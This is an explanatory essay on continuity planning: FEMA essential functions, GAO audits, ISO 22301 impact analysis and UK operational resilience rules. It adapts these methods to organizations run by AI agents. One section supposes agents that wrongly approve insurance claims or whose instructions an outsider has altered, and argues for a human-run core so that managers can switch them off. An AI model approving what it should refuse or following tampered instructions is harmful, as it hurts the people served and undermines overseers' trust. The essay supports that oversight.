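# Deciding which functions a reduced staff keeps running: continuity planning and its use for AI-run organizations

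## What a continuity plan decides

Continuity planning means deciding in advance which of an organization's functions must continue when it loses most of its staff, systems or buildings, and which can wait. Government departments, banks, hospitals and universities all do it. The resulting continuity plan lists the functions to keep, the people who will perform them and what those people will need.

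Continuity planners prepare for situations in which an organization has its full working capacity on Monday evening and a tenth of it on Tuesday morning, because of a flood, a cyberattack or an epidemic. The remaining staff cannot do everything, and they have little time to argue about what to leave out. If nobody has set priorities in advance, they will probably do the work they happen to know, or answer whoever calls first. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which oversees continuity planning across the executive branch, told agency heads in *Federal Continuity Directive 2* (2008) that setting priorities is difficult, but that organizations should not wait for a crisis to find out what is important.

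The choice also has to come early because the rest of the plan depends on it. Once planners have named a function as essential, they find staff, records, equipment and space for it. FEMA warned agencies against listing too few functions or too many. If a function is left off the list, nobody makes arrangements for it, and it stops. An agency that lists too many may be unable to support them all properly, and the most important ones suffer with the rest.

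### The basic concepts

Most of the method can be explained with four terms. The example for all four is an invented payroll office that pays a company's 2,000 employees on the last working day of each month.

An *essential function* is one that an organization must perform when required, whatever the conditions, because deferring it too long would make the mission fail. It does not have to be continuous. Paying wages is an essential function of the payroll office, although the office does it on only one day a month. FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), which contains the current US rules, explicitly distinguishes "essential" from "continuous". One of its examples is a report that helps the President decide whether to declare a major disaster. The President must have the report within two hours of the event, but on most days nobody writes one. Some government activities do have to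 continue with little or no interruption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Continuity Policy*, an overview for members of Congress.

The *maximum tolerable downtime* is the longest a function can stop before the harm becomes unacceptable. If the company judges that employees could not pay their rent once wages were more than three days late, the maximum tolerable downtime for paying wages is three days. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) calls this limit the maximum tolerable period of disruption. The limit depends on the harm to the people affected by the interruption. A payroll office that needs a week to recover still has a three-day limit, so its recovery is too slow.

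The *recovery time objective* is the target time for resuming an activity, and planners set it shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime. The payroll office might aim to pay wages within one day of the due date, which leaves a margin of two days before the maximum. In the University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* glossary, which collects the ISO definitions, the term covers any disrupted activity. FEMA defines it more narrowly, as the longest time that information and data can be unavailable before the function suffers. The ISO sense fits a question about staff better.

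The *minimum service level*, which practitioners call the minimum business continuity objective, is the lowest output that is still acceptable during a disruption. The payroll office could pay every employee last month's basic salary and leave overtime, bonuses and corrections until later.

The last two terms belong together because the ISO definition, as reproduced by the University of Oxford, describes the recovery time objective as the time for resuming an activity at a specified minimum capacity. A target of "back within a day" means little unless it also states that capacity. The capacity chosen also has a large effect on how many people the function needs. Suppose that a normal monthly payroll takes ten people five days, or 50 person-days, because they must check hours, absences and tax changes. Repeating last month's basic payments might take two people one day. Two people could then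 meet a three-day limit if the reduced payroll were acceptable, but not if the full payroll were required.

### Deferring, reducing and dropping

Planners who free up staff have three ways of giving something up, and it is worth keeping them apart because they have different costs.

An organization defers a function when it stops the work now and means to do it later, so the work piles up in the meantime. Suppose an office receives 50 routine requests a day and stops handling them for 20 working days, or about a month. When it resumes, 1,000 requests are waiting and 50 more still arrive each day. If the full staff can handle 60 a day, the backlog shrinks by only ten a day and takes another 100 working days, or about five months, to clear. Recovery time depends heavily on how much spare capacity the office has after the disruption, and offices seldom have much.

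Running a function at a lower level means continuing the work for fewer people, more slowly, or in a simpler form. The flat payroll payment is an example, and it shows that a reduced service often defers some of the work, since somebody will later have to work out the missing overtime and recover the overpayments. A planner who counts only the effort saved during the disruption will underestimate the effort needed afterwards.

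Dropping a function means stopping it with no intention of making up the missed work. The payroll office might decide not to produce the monthly cost reports that department heads like to have during the disruption, and not to write the missing ones afterward. This leaves no backlog, so it is the least work for the staff. But the people who relied on the work never get what they missed, and somebody needs the authority to impose that loss. A company director can usually end a report, but the head of a public agency usually cannot end a function that a statute requires.

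FEMA tells agencies to classify a function as nonessential if they can defer it until after an emergency. A nonessential function may still be valuable, and the law may require it. An essential function can also wait, but only up to its maximum tolerable downtime.

A continuity plan assumes that the emergency will end, so its list of deferrable functions is only reliable for a disruption of about the length its writers expected. FEMA requires agencies to be able to perform their essential functions within 12 hours of activating the plan and sustain them for at least 30 days or until normal operations resume. Staff training, equipment maintenance and audits can usually wait 30 days. Few organizations could put them off for a year without damage, and some other deferred work would no longer be worth doing by then.

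### From government survival to business continuity

Two lines of practice produced these ideas, and they began from different fears.

The US government's continuity planning began with the threat of nuclear war. From President Dwight Eisenhower's time onwards, officials prepared for the destruction of Washington. They built protected sites such as Mount Weather in Virginia and a bunker for Congress at the Greenbrier resort in West Virginia, and they decided in advance who would take over Cabinet posts if the holders died. The main aim was to ensure that somebody with lawful authority would still be there to govern, which planners call continuity of government. Continuity of operations is the more ordinary matter of whether an individual organization can keep performing its essential functions, and FEMA's *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2018) extends it to states, tribes, charities and companies.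 In *Continuity of Operations (COOP) in the Executive Branch*, Petersen (2005) described operations planning as a segment of federal contingency planning linked to continuity of government.

Federal continuity-of-operations planning took its modern form after the Cold War. A 1988 executive order had already made the head of each department responsible for continuing essential functions in a national security emergency. In October 1998 President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 67, which covered the full range of post-Cold War threats. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the directive required agencies to write continuity plans and put FEMA in charge of guiding and assessing them. In a July 1999 circular, FEMA told agencies to identify their essential functions first and base the later planning steps on them.

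Many agencies found that first step hard. GAO's *Continuity of Operations* (2004) compared 34 plans with FEMA's guidance and found that they listed anywhere from 3 to 399 essential functions. Some of these functions appeared to be of secondary importance, while agencies had left out programs that the government had earlier classed as high-impact, a class that included Medicare, food stamps and border inspections. Even for a large department, 399 functions seems too many to reflect a choice about priorities. In 2005, GAO reported a range of 3 to 538 and traced much of the trouble to FEMA's guidance, which had given agencies no specific criteria for identifying essential functions. It added that newer guidance from FEMA and the White House did much to fix this. The episode suggests that officials need a test for what is essential, because even sensible officials will not agree without one.

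After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the administration of President George W. Bush put the government's continuity plans into use, sending a rotating staff of 75 to 150 senior officials and other workers to two secure sites on the East Coast. In May 2007 Bush replaced the 1998 directive with a new national continuity policy. That policy set out the National Essential Functions, the broad responsibilities that every federal continuity plan supports. FEMA's 2008 directive gave agencies a procedure for connecting their work to those functions. President Barack Obama issued the next version of the policy, Presidential Policy Directive 40, in 2016, and FEMA wrote its 2024 rules under it.

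In the early 1970s, companies began to need ways of recovering their information systems after a disaster. Business continuity management grew out of that need, according to *An introduction to ICT continuity based on BS 25777* from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage information technology. Early disaster planning concentrated on restoring facilities. In the mid-1980s, the idea took shape that directors are responsible for keeping the business itself working, whatever happens to its machines and premises. *The evolution of business continuity management* (Herbane, 2010) traces the practice from the 1970s and shows that legislation, regulations and standards also shaped it, alongside managers, by increasingly requiring organizations to carry out specific continuity activities. Particular events shaped those rules.

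Standards bodies then wrote the practice down. Britain had a code of practice, BS 25999, by 2006. According to *The resilience test*, from the British national standards body BSI, growing use of the British standards around the world led up to the first international one, ISO 22301, in 2012. ISO published a second edition in October 2019 that clarified the requirements and added no new ones. The standard applies to organizations of any type or size and covers delivering products and services at an "acceptable predefined capacity" during a disruption. That phrase includes the two central commitments of a continuity plan, that the organization will deliver less than usual and that it has decided beforehand how much less.

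### Organizations run by AI agents

Federal planners started from the loss of people, and business planners from the loss of machines. In most organizations these losses still happen separately. If the computers fail, the clerks who understand the work can go back to paper for a while, and if an epidemic keeps the clerks at home, the computers still hold the records. An organization that has given its work to AI agents can suffer both losses at once.

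An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. For example, an agent might read an insurance claim, look up the policy, write to the customer and order the payment. In an *AI-run organization*, AI agents do most of the operating work, and there are too few people to do it at the same volume. A company whose agents draft letters for a full staff of clerks doesn't meet this definition, because the clerks could keep up the work without the agents, though more slowly.

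If the agents stop, the people who remain are the reduced staff of a continuity plan. The agents may fail, for instance when the supplier of the underlying model has an outage or withdraws the service. Managers may also have to decide whether to switch the agents off because people no longer trust them, even though every system still runs. For example, a reviewer might find that the agents have been approving claims they should have refused, or security staff might discover that an outsider has changed the agents' instructions.

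That decision is much harder if switching off the agents would stop all work, because managers will then be under strong pressure to leave them running and hope the suspicion is mistaken. The organization needs a *human-run core* before switching them off is a practical option. This core is the set of functions that the remaining people can perform, at reduced service levels, without the AI agents.

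A reduced staff may be able to keep only a small part of the work running. Suppose that 12 people oversee agents that do the work of 200 insurance clerks. If the agents stop, the 12 can do only 6 percent of the usual work, even if all of them know how to handle a claim. Asking each department to trim its work would not be enough. The insurer would have to pick out the few claims that cannot wait, such as those of families whose houses have burned down, perhaps pay a fixed interim sum on each, and defer or drop nearly everything else. Continuity planners have a procedure for making that kind of choice, but they developed it for missing human workers. It is unclear how much of it applies when the missing workers are AI agents and the people left may not have done the work themselves for years.

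A manager who has learned the method should be able to separate an organization's functions into those that can wait and those that cannot, set a time limit and a minimum service level for each one that cannot, and work out whether enough people are available to run them. Directors, auditors and regulators are more likely to read a finished plan that describes a human-run core. They should be able to judge whether the people named in it could run that core at short notice with the AI agents switched off.

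## Sorting functions into essential and deferrable: the US federal method

US federal agencies sort their functions by asking whether each one can wait until the emergency is over. FEMA set out the procedure in its August 2024 directive, which replaced one from June 2017. Planners list what the agency does under law, mark each function as essential or nonessential, and take the result to the agency's leaders. They then pick the few functions the whole government depends on and submit those to reviewers outside the agency.

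### Listing and sorting

Planners start by listing the agency's *government functions*, FEMA's term for work that a statute, regulation, presidential directive or other legal authority assigns to an executive branch agency. The list covers the major functions that directly support the agency's lasting mission. For each function, planners record a plain description, the legal authority that requires it, its output (the resulting product, service or action), and its *mission owner*, the official responsible for it. FEMA wants mission owners, senior leaders and lawyers to do this work together. It also tells them to look beyond headquarters, because agencies perform most of their essential functions elsewhere.

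In practice, planners then mark each function as essential or deferrable by comparing its maximum tolerable downtime with the length of the emergency. If the downtime is longer, the function can wait until the emergency is over. Under FEMA's rule, an agency cannot defer an essential function past its maximum tolerable downtime. That rule alone does not separate essential functions from deferrable ones, because no agency can safely defer any function past that point.

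Suppose an agency pays a quarterly grant to local clinics, and the clinics could manage if the money came up to 45 days late. An emergency begins on the day the payment is due. If it lasts 30 days, the agency can defer the payment and still make it in time, but if it lasts 60 days, deferring the payment would close clinics. FEMA doesn't say how long an emergency planners should assume for this test. Many will probably assume 30 days, since agencies must be able to sustain their essential functions for at least that long.

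A *mission essential function* (MEF) is an essential function that directly accomplishes the agency's own mission. Because missions differ, an MEF is usually unique to one agency. FEMA classifies internal work such as providing a secure workplace or keeping the computers running as essential supporting activities, not MEFs, although the mission might fail without it. Planners identify these activities later, when they analyze what each MEF needs.

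The agency's leaders now validate the list. FEMA places this approval early so that staff do not spend months analyzing the wrong functions. Leaders approve the MEFs again when the analyses are complete.

### Leading disaster recovery: one function on the forms

FEMA's forms are blank, but the directive contains one real MEF from the agency's list, which is to lead and coordinate national recovery after a disaster. The table shows how the main entries might look for this function. The function and its output follow FEMA's statement, and the legal basis follows FEMA's account of the Homeland Security Act in its 2023 framework directive. The other entries are invented.

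| Entry | Leading disaster recovery |
|---|---|
| Function | Lead and coordinate national recovery efforts after a disaster |
| Legal basis | Homeland Security Act, under which FEMA leads the national effort to recover from disasters |
| Mission owner | The senior official in charge of recovery |
| Output | Suitable federal aid reaches the affected people and region in time |
| Impact if not performed | Families stay in shelters longer, and agencies duplicate some work and miss other work |
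| Maximum tolerable downtime | 24 hours |
| Acceptable reduction | Continue urgent housing aid; postpone long-term rebuilding plans |
| Outside dependencies | State governments, other federal agencies, relief charities |
| Result | Essential, and an MEF |

The downtime entry determines the result. Disaster recovery takes months, and if the work of coordinating it can stop for only 24 hours, that work cannot wait until the emergency has passed.

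Now suppose the same office must also send Congress a yearly evaluation of past recovery programs. The evaluation has a legal basis, an output and a mission owner, just as disaster recovery does. But if Congress could accept it two months late, it is nonessential in a 30-day emergency. On the form, the two functions differ mainly in how much downtime each can tolerate.

### Functions the whole government depends on

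Above the agencies' own missions stand the eight National Essential Functions (NEFs). In short form they are:

1. Keep constitutional government functioning, including its three separate branches.
2. Provide leadership that the nation and the world can see, and keep the public's trust.
3. Defend the country against its enemies and prevent attacks.
4. Maintain relations with other countries.
5. Protect the homeland against threats and bring those who commit crimes or attacks to justice.
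6. Respond to an attack or other incident and recover from its effects at home.
7. Protect the economy and keep public confidence in the financial system.
8. Provide federal services for national health, safety and welfare.

FEMA numbers the NEFs but does not state that the numbers are a ranking. The order does fit a policy that grew out of planning for nuclear war. Constitutional government comes first, followed by visible leadership and public trust, and the services that most citizens deal with come last. There is also a practical case for this order, because a government with lawful leaders can restart a stopped service, but a service with nobody entitled to direct it or pay for it will probably not last long. A company that borrowed the method would need its own short list of purposes at this level, because its managers would otherwise have no standard for comparing the claims of different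 departments.

An agency nominates an MEF as a candidate *primary mission essential function* (PMEF) if the function must run continuously to keep an NEF going without interruption. Leading disaster recovery plainly supports the sixth NEF, but it is less clear whether it must run continuously. FEMA has agencies state a maximum tolerable downtime for every candidate, so "continuously" must allow some interruption, but the directive gives no limit in hours. An agency may also combine several MEFs into one PMEF. Recovery might qualify more easily if the agency bundled it with the immediate response to a disaster. The agency would then have to assess the risks to the bundle as well as to each part, because the bundle may be vulnerable in ways its parts are not.

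In its application, the agency describes how the function contributes to a specific NEF, why no other agency does the same thing, and what the political and practical consequences would be if the function failed. An official at deputy level or higher approves the application. An Interagency Board of specialists from different agencies then examines the connection between the function and the NEF. FEMA forwards the board's recommendations to the National Continuity Coordinator, the President's assistant for homeland security and counterterrorism, who makes the final decision.

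Agencies must review their MEFs and PMEFs every two years. FEMA expects that most MEFs will not support an NEF. Some agencies have no PMEFs, but they must still be able to perform their own essential functions.

### Twelve hours and thirty days

An agency must be ready to resume every essential function within 12 hours and continue it for at least 30 days, even if the function's maximum tolerable downtime is five days. If the maximum is only two hours, the agency must arrange to resume the function sooner.

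The 12 hours start when leaders activate the continuity plan, which may be well after the work has stopped. If a cyberattack halts an agency's systems at 6 a.m. and its leaders, hoping for a quick repair, wait until 4 p.m. to activate the plan, the agency has until 4 a.m. the next day, 22 hours after the interruption began. Disaster recovery, with its invented limit of 24 hours, would still resume in time, but a function with a limit of 15 hours would not, even though the agency had followed the rule.

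FEMA requires agencies to budget for at least 30 days of operation. It sets the same 12-hour and 30-day requirement for devolution, in which other staff take over the functions. Staffing one desk day and night for 30 days takes 720 hours of work. A person working 50 hours a week supplies about 214 hours in that time, so a plan needs to name four people for the desk.

### Whether the policy still stands

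FEMA's 2024 procedure is based on President Obama's 2016 directive, which a newer policy has probably replaced. On January 19, 2025, the day before leaving office, President Joe Biden issued a National Security Memorandum also titled *National Continuity Policy*. The White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025), signed the same day, assigns a role to a committee that the memorandum describes.

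Two months later, President Donald Trump ordered a review of continuity policies. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) lists the January memorandum among the policies to review, but not the 2016 directive. Neither order explicitly says that the memorandum superseded the older directive, but that would most easily explain the omission.

Trump's order gave the national security adviser 180 days, until mid-September 2025, to review all national continuity policies and recommend changes. It criticizes the government for organizing preparedness through "overlapping and overbroad" functions. It lists six sets of these functions, including the NEFs and the PMEFs, and gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to propose changes to them. The MEFs are not on that list, so agencies might keep sorting their own work in much the same way even if the White House rewrote the national categories.

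The outcome of the review is unclear. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), which the new continuity policy was supposed to implement, appeared in June 2026, about a year after its deadline. It describes preserving constitutional government as part of the federal role, but it doesn't mention NEFs or PMEFs or announce a new continuity policy. It rejects the "all-hazards" approach, in which planners prepare for any emergency regardless of its cause, and calls for spending according to measured risk. That would affect how agencies choose protective measures more than how they sort functions, because a function's maximum tolerable downtime depends little on what interrupted it.

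The White House could also have adopted a new policy without publishing it. The 1998 directive was top secret, and GAO had to audit agencies' continuity plans without it because the National Security Council did not provide the copy GAO requested. FEMA's 2024 directive therefore appears to remain the working procedure, even though the policy above it has probably changed.

### How the lists grow

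Inside almost any office, the work looks essential. The people who do it know exactly what goes wrong when it is late, and they know much less about what happens next door. They also have reasons to want the label. An essential function gets staff, equipment and space in the continuity plan. "Nonessential" sounds like a judgment on the people who do the work, and perhaps like a warning about the next budget. (In a government shutdown, a separate legal test decides who keeps working.)

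Even if each office's request is reasonable, the total can exceed the space available. Suppose an agency has ten offices and an alternate site with room for 40 people. If each office lists four functions and asks for three people per function, it requests 12 places, and the ten offices together request 120.

GAO's 2004 audit examined continuity plans from the headquarters of large civilian departments and their component agencies, as the plans stood on October 1, 2002. Five of the 34 plans named no essential functions, while others listed as many as 399. Some of the listed functions were clearly important, such as continuing to pay the government's obligations, but others were harder to defend, such as "schedule all activities of the Secretary."

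The range alone is weak evidence of inflation, because a department that lists every task separately will have a longer list than one that groups its tasks under broad headings. The omissions are more telling. In March 1999, while preparing for the year 2000 computer problem, the Office of Management and Budget identified 42 federal programs with a high impact on the public. The agencies in GAO's audit were responsible for 38 of these programs but left 20 of them off their lists of essential functions. One department's list included writing speeches and articles for its Secretary and Deputy Secretary but omitted 9 of its 10 high-impact programs.

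So the lists were both too long and incomplete, probably because the two groups of planners chose functions differently. Those who prepared for the year 2000 began with programs that the public relied on, identified the partners who helped deliver them, and tested the exchange of data between them. Headquarters staff who draw up a continuity plan may begin with everything headquarters offices do, including writing speeches. GAO also found that more than three-quarters of the plans did not fully identify the other organizations on which their functions depended.

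GAO blamed both the lack of criteria in FEMA's guidance and FEMA's failure to check agencies' choices of essential functions. FEMA had assessed the agencies' continuity planning without reviewing those choices, and it had run no tests or exercises to confirm that they were right.

In a second audit in 2005, GAO examined 45 plans in force on May 1, 2004. The longest list of essential functions now had 538 entries. One entry was "provide advice to the Under Secretary." GAO also drew up eight sound practices for choosing and validating essential functions, including analyzing the risks to each function and the impact of losing it. It asked 23 agencies whether they followed these practices. Many said they did, but few could supply enough documents to confirm it. Agencies had improved their tests, training and exercises since 2002, but 31 of the 45 plans still did not fully identify the critical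 systems and data their essential functions needed.

Both audits measured plans against FEMA's 1999 guidance. They are good evidence of what agencies do when the rules are loose, but they cannot show how well the 2024 procedure works.

### What keeps a list short

The 2024 procedure would remove some entries that GAO criticized. Planners must now connect each MEF to a legal authority and to the agency's mission, which few speechwriting offices could do. As support work, speechwriting would count as an essential supporting activity only if an essential function would fail without it. The same rule would probably reclassify as support work some entries that GAO thought clearly important, such as protecting critical facilities and records.

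A legal basis is nevertheless a poor test of urgency, because every government function has one by FEMA's definition. Asking for it excludes habits and internal services, but it cannot rank the lawful work that remains, as the comparison between disaster recovery and the yearly evaluation showed. It may even help an office defend a weak claim, because the office can argue that deferring its work would break the law. The test is even less useful outside government. A company can point to contracts and regulations for some functions, but much of its work has no specific legal basis, including work that its customers could not do without.

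Leaders see all the claims together, so they should be better placed to limit the list. But a leader who removes a function offends the office that proposed it and will take the blame if the function turns out to matter, while approving one more entry causes almost no trouble that day. FEMA sets no maximum number of MEFs. It tells agencies to prioritize them but gives no method of ranking, only the steps of completing the data sheets and submitting them for approval. The Interagency Board reviews only candidate PMEFs. FEMA must assess each agency's continuity capability every two years, but under the 2024 procedure the agency that proposes an ordinary MEF also gives it final approval.

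The 12-hour and 30-day requirement is probably a stronger restraint than either, because an office that wants its function on the list has to state how many people it needs, what skills they must have, where they will work and what 30 days will cost. If leaders can see that offices have requested 120 places at a site that holds 40, they have to make cuts.

That works only if somebody checks that the people and places exist. Otherwise, an agency can list 538 functions with little more effort than it takes to list five. In 2005 FEMA was introducing an online system for agencies to report their readiness, and GAO objected that FEMA did not plan to verify the reports.

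When resources are short, FEMA's 2023 framework gives priority to functions with little or no allowable downtime. Even on a well-checked list, an office that wants priority therefore has a reason to claim a very short limit. Leaders can test a claim of four hours only by asking who would be harmed in the fifth hour, and how badly.

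## Setting time limits and minimum service levels: the ISO 22301 method

ISO's method begins by asking who would suffer if a piece of work stopped, and how soon. Leaders can use the same question to check an inflated claim. Clause 8.2.2 of ISO 22301 (ISO, 2019) requires organizations that follow the standard to answer it with a *business impact analysis* (BIA), a study of how the harm from a disruption grows over time. Breaking the law has no special status in this analysis and counts as one kind of harm among several, so a company can use the method even if no statute requires any of its work.

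ISO's companion guide *Security and resilience* (ISO/TS 22317, 2021) explains how to carry out the analysis. ISO lets organizations adapt the procedure, but the basic steps are the same for all.

### From harm to a time limit

The example is an invented public office that pays benefits to people on low incomes. It makes regular payments, gives emergency hardship payments to people with no money for food or heating, decides new claims, hears appeals, investigates fraud and publishes statistics. Statutes require all six functions, so the office cannot tell from the law alone which ones to keep running.

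ISO wants top managers to begin by ranking the services that the public or customers receive. Top managers have the widest view of the organization and can override contracts and other obligations in exceptional circumstances. The people in charge of each activity then work out the details, and the leader of the analysis checks that their answers are consistent. ISO warns that some people overstate or understate what they need.

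Planners need to agree on which types of harm count. ISO suggests types such as financial loss, danger to health and safety, breaches of law or contract, and damage to reputation. Planners also need criteria for judging how severe each type is. They can set a single threshold, such as a regulator suspending the company's license, or define a scale of levels. ISO's sample scale runs from 0, for no impact, to 5, which for several types means the business fails.

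The benefits office might use four types of impact: harm to claimants, breach of legal duties, loss of public money and loss of public trust. For harm to claimants, level 2 could mean inconvenience, level 3 unpaid bills, and level 4 going without food, heating or a home. The managers decide that level 4 is unacceptable for any type. ISO advises organizations to make the criteria as objective and measurable as possible. The managers could improve the definition of level 4 by including the number of households affected, because people can argue about what counts as serious hardship.

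Planners then list the activities needed to deliver each service. ISO defines an activity as one or more tasks with a defined output. A function such as regular payments would usually contain several activities, including calculating the amounts and sending the payment file to the bank. To keep the example short, each function here counts as one activity.

The next step is to rate the harm at several points after the work stops. ISO's sample points run from one hour to one week, but a benefits office has to look further ahead. Suppose it stops deciding new claims. After a day, the harm to claimants is level 1, because few people expect a decision that quickly. It reaches level 2 after three days and level 3 after a week, when some claimants stop paying their bills. It reaches level 4 after 14 days, when some have used up their savings and everything they could borrow.

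Other types of harm may grow differently. Public trust might hardly change for ten days and then drop sharply when a newspaper reports on a family that has lost its home. Planners should base the time limit on whichever type of harm becomes unacceptable first, not on an average. If the ratings after 14 days are 4 for claimants, 2 for legal duties, 1 for public money and 3 for trust, the average is only 2.5, which would hide that people are going hungry.

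The maximum tolerable downtime is the point at which the harm becomes unacceptable, which for new claims is 14 days. ISO tells planners to assume the disruption comes at the worst possible moment. For regular payments, that is the morning they are due. If the office assumed a disruption just after payday, the limit would look much longer than it is.

Finally, planners set a recovery time objective (RTO) and a minimum service level. ISO requires only that the RTO be no longer than the maximum downtime. The office aims to resume new claims after 10 days, four days before the maximum downtime, which leaves time to deal with problems. For hardship payments, the margin is only 12 hours. The RTO and the maximum downtime both run from the disruption, unlike the federal 12-hour limit.

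| Function | Reason for the limit | Maximum downtime | RTO | Minimum level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship payments | Recipients have no money for food or heating | 1 day | 12 hours | 100% | Prioritized |
| Regular payments | Most households can manage for a few days, then miss rent and meals | 3 days | 2 days | 100% | Prioritized |
| New claims | Some applicants run out of savings and credit after two weeks | 14 days | 10 days | 30% | Prioritized |
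| Appeals | People whom the office wrongly refused may lose their homes after a month | 30 days | 21 days | 20% | Prioritized |
| Fraud investigation | Losses grow slowly, and the office can recover some of the money later | 60 days | None set | None set | Deferred |
| Statistics | Users can work with older figures for about three months | 90 days | None set | None set | Deferred |

The first four functions are the office's *prioritized activities*, ISO's term for activities that need urgent attention during a disruption to avoid unacceptable harm. Planners sort the activities by RTO, and top managers approve the selection. ISO sets no cutoff. The office is planning for a 30-day disruption, so it keeps appeals, which would reach their time limit on the last day, and defers fraud investigation.

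That decision is valid for only 60 days. ISO warns that an organization may end up with no recovery arrangements for activities it leaves off the list. If a disruption seemed likely to last into a third month, the office would need to find investigators well before day 60 and would be wise to write that deadline into the plan.

### Choosing the minimum level

ISO lets planners express the minimum level as a percentage, a ratio or a quantity. Each of the percentages for the benefits office depends on a choice about who gets served.

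For hardship and regular payments, 100 percent means that everyone who is due a payment gets one. Paying only half of the claimants would not be an acceptable service. The office might still save effort by repeating the previous amounts and correcting them later, as the payroll office did.

The 30 percent for new claims is harder to interpret. The office decides no claims for the first ten days, so ten days' worth are waiting when it resumes. After that, it decides 30 of every 100 claims that arrive, so the backlog grows by 0.7 days' worth each day. By day 30 the backlog is 24 days' worth of claims.

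If the staff took the oldest claims first, they would decide only six days' worth in those 20 days. Someone who applied on day 7 would still be waiting on day 30, 23 days after applying, although the office had set a limit of 14 days. The office would have met its RTO and its minimum level, but many applicants would still have suffered unacceptable harm.

The staff therefore have to pick out the urgent claims, such as those from people with no other income, and the 30 percent level is right only if about 30 percent of claims are urgent. The office could estimate that share from a sample of past claims. People will already be waiting when work resumes, so the office might have to run above 30 percent for a while.

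The functions also affect one another. Some applicants whose claims are waiting will run out of money and ask for hardship payments. Paying 100 percent of hardship requests could mean paying many more people than usual when the office is short of staff. ISO tells planners to consider backlogs and connections between activities for this sort of reason. Lowering the service level for one function can increase the work another requires, and planners who set each row of the table separately will probably miss this.

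A minimum level is also temporary. An office may be able to justify running at 30 percent for one month but not for three. ISO expects top managers to decide how quickly each service must return to full capacity, and notes that an activity may need more resources than usual to clear its backlog.

### The federal risk score

US agencies also carry out a BIA, but they use the name for a study of threats. In FEMA's procedure, planners first set a maximum tolerable downtime for each essential function, then use the BIA to consider what might interrupt it, such as a flood, a power cut or a cyberattack. ISO puts the study of threats in a separate risk assessment, which covers the prioritized activities and the resources they need.

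FEMA has agencies rate each threat from 1 to 5 in three ways. Likelihood runs from very unlikely to very likely, and vulnerability from highly resilient to highly vulnerable. An impact of 5 means that the function stops for longer than its maximum tolerable downtime, while 3 means that staff use a backup arrangement and keep it going with little or no interruption. In FEMA's example formula, planners multiply the ratings:

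Risk = likelihood × vulnerability × impact

Suppose the benefits office considers a cyberattack on its payment system. It rates the attack as likely (4) and its own vulnerability as moderate (3), and expects regular payments to stop for more than three days (5). The score is 4 × 3 × 5 = 60, out of a possible 125.

Now suppose the office rates a power cut as very likely (5) and its equipment as quite vulnerable (4), but a generator would keep payments going with hardly any interruption (3). The score is 5 × 4 × 3 = 60, the same as for the cyberattack, even though the cyberattack would leave people without money for rent and the power cut would barely affect them.

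The scores mislead because the ratings are only ranks. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. If each step up the impact scale doubled the harm, the five levels would be worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The cyberattack would then score 4 × 3 × 16 = 192 and the power cut 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. The doubling scale and the original 1 to 5 scale put the levels in the same order, so the ranks alone give no reason to prefer either. Likelihood has a similar problem, because a very likely event may be 50 times as probable as a very unlikely one but counts for only five times as much.

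The scales also overlap. FEMA suggests that agencies describe impact as the chance that the function will fail, from almost none to almost certain. A function that depends on one old server would then get high ratings for both vulnerability and impact, so planners would count the same weakness twice.

FEMA calls the formula a simplified example and encourages agencies to adapt it. The formula, used loosely, can help agencies decide which threats to discuss first and where to spend money on protection, but it is much less useful for deciding what a reduced staff should do. Once most of the staff have gone, the likelihood of losing them no longer matters, but managers still need to know that hardship payments can stop for at most a day.

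### Financial rules and harm to outsiders

ISO defines the maximum downtime as the time it takes for the impact to become unacceptable to the organization. Judging impact from the organization's standpoint makes little difference to the benefits office, whose purpose is to support claimants, but it can matter a great deal in a company. Many of the impacts in ISO's guide come from other people's reactions, such as customers leaving or regulators imposing fines. Customers who cannot easily leave or complain might therefore suffer badly from an interruption that does the company little harm.

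UK financial regulators have closed much of that gap. They published their final operational resilience rules in March 2021, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2025). Since March 31, 2025, banks, insurers, payment companies and several other kinds of firm have had to be able to keep disruption within set limits.

*Operational resilience* (2026), a review by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of those regulators, defines the two main terms. An *important business service* is one that a firm provides to clients and that, if disrupted, could cause them intolerable harm or threaten the stability of the financial system or orderly markets. An *impact tolerance* is the maximum tolerable disruption to that service, measured in time and, where relevant, in other ways. For example, a bank might limit disruption to card payments to two days or a certain number of failed payments,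 whichever comes first.

An impact tolerance is close to ISO's maximum tolerable downtime, but a firm cannot justify a long tolerance by showing that the firm itself would survive the interruption. The firm must also be able to stay within the limit during a severe but plausible disruption. Impact tolerances cover only services to clients, so a bank's payroll would not qualify, although the bank might need it to keep its staff.

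Firms have still found the limits hard to choose. In 2024 the FCA found that firms set widely varying impact tolerances and did not always justify them, according to FIN's *FCA publishes operational resilience tips* (2024). Some also left out services that competitors could provide if necessary, and the FCA objected to excluding a service on a single factor like that. A customer who needs to make a payment today may not have time to open an account elsewhere, and competitors might not cope if all of a large bank's customers turned to them at once.

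By March 2026 the FCA saw good progress but recognized that many firms would struggle to stay within their tolerances during a severe cyberattack or a major outage at an outside supplier. It cited the 2025 outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare as the kind of event firms should test for. An organization whose AI agents all run on one supplier's model has a similar exposure, which a well-chosen time limit does not reduce.

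The European Union uses a different test. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, treats a function as *critical or important* if its disruption would materially impair the firm's financial performance, the soundness or continuity of its services, or its compliance with its authorization and other financial services law. The definition is mainly about the firm, although customers benefit from the continuity of services. Because legal compliance counts separately, a report that a bank must send to its supervisor might qualify in the EU even if no customer would notice it was missing. It would not be an important business service in the UK, because the bank does not provide it to a client.

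The UK definition seems the better model for a benefits office, or any organization whose users can't get the service elsewhere. Managers there can keep ISO's steps and put harm to the people they serve first among the types of impact.

### Is impact analysis worth the effort?

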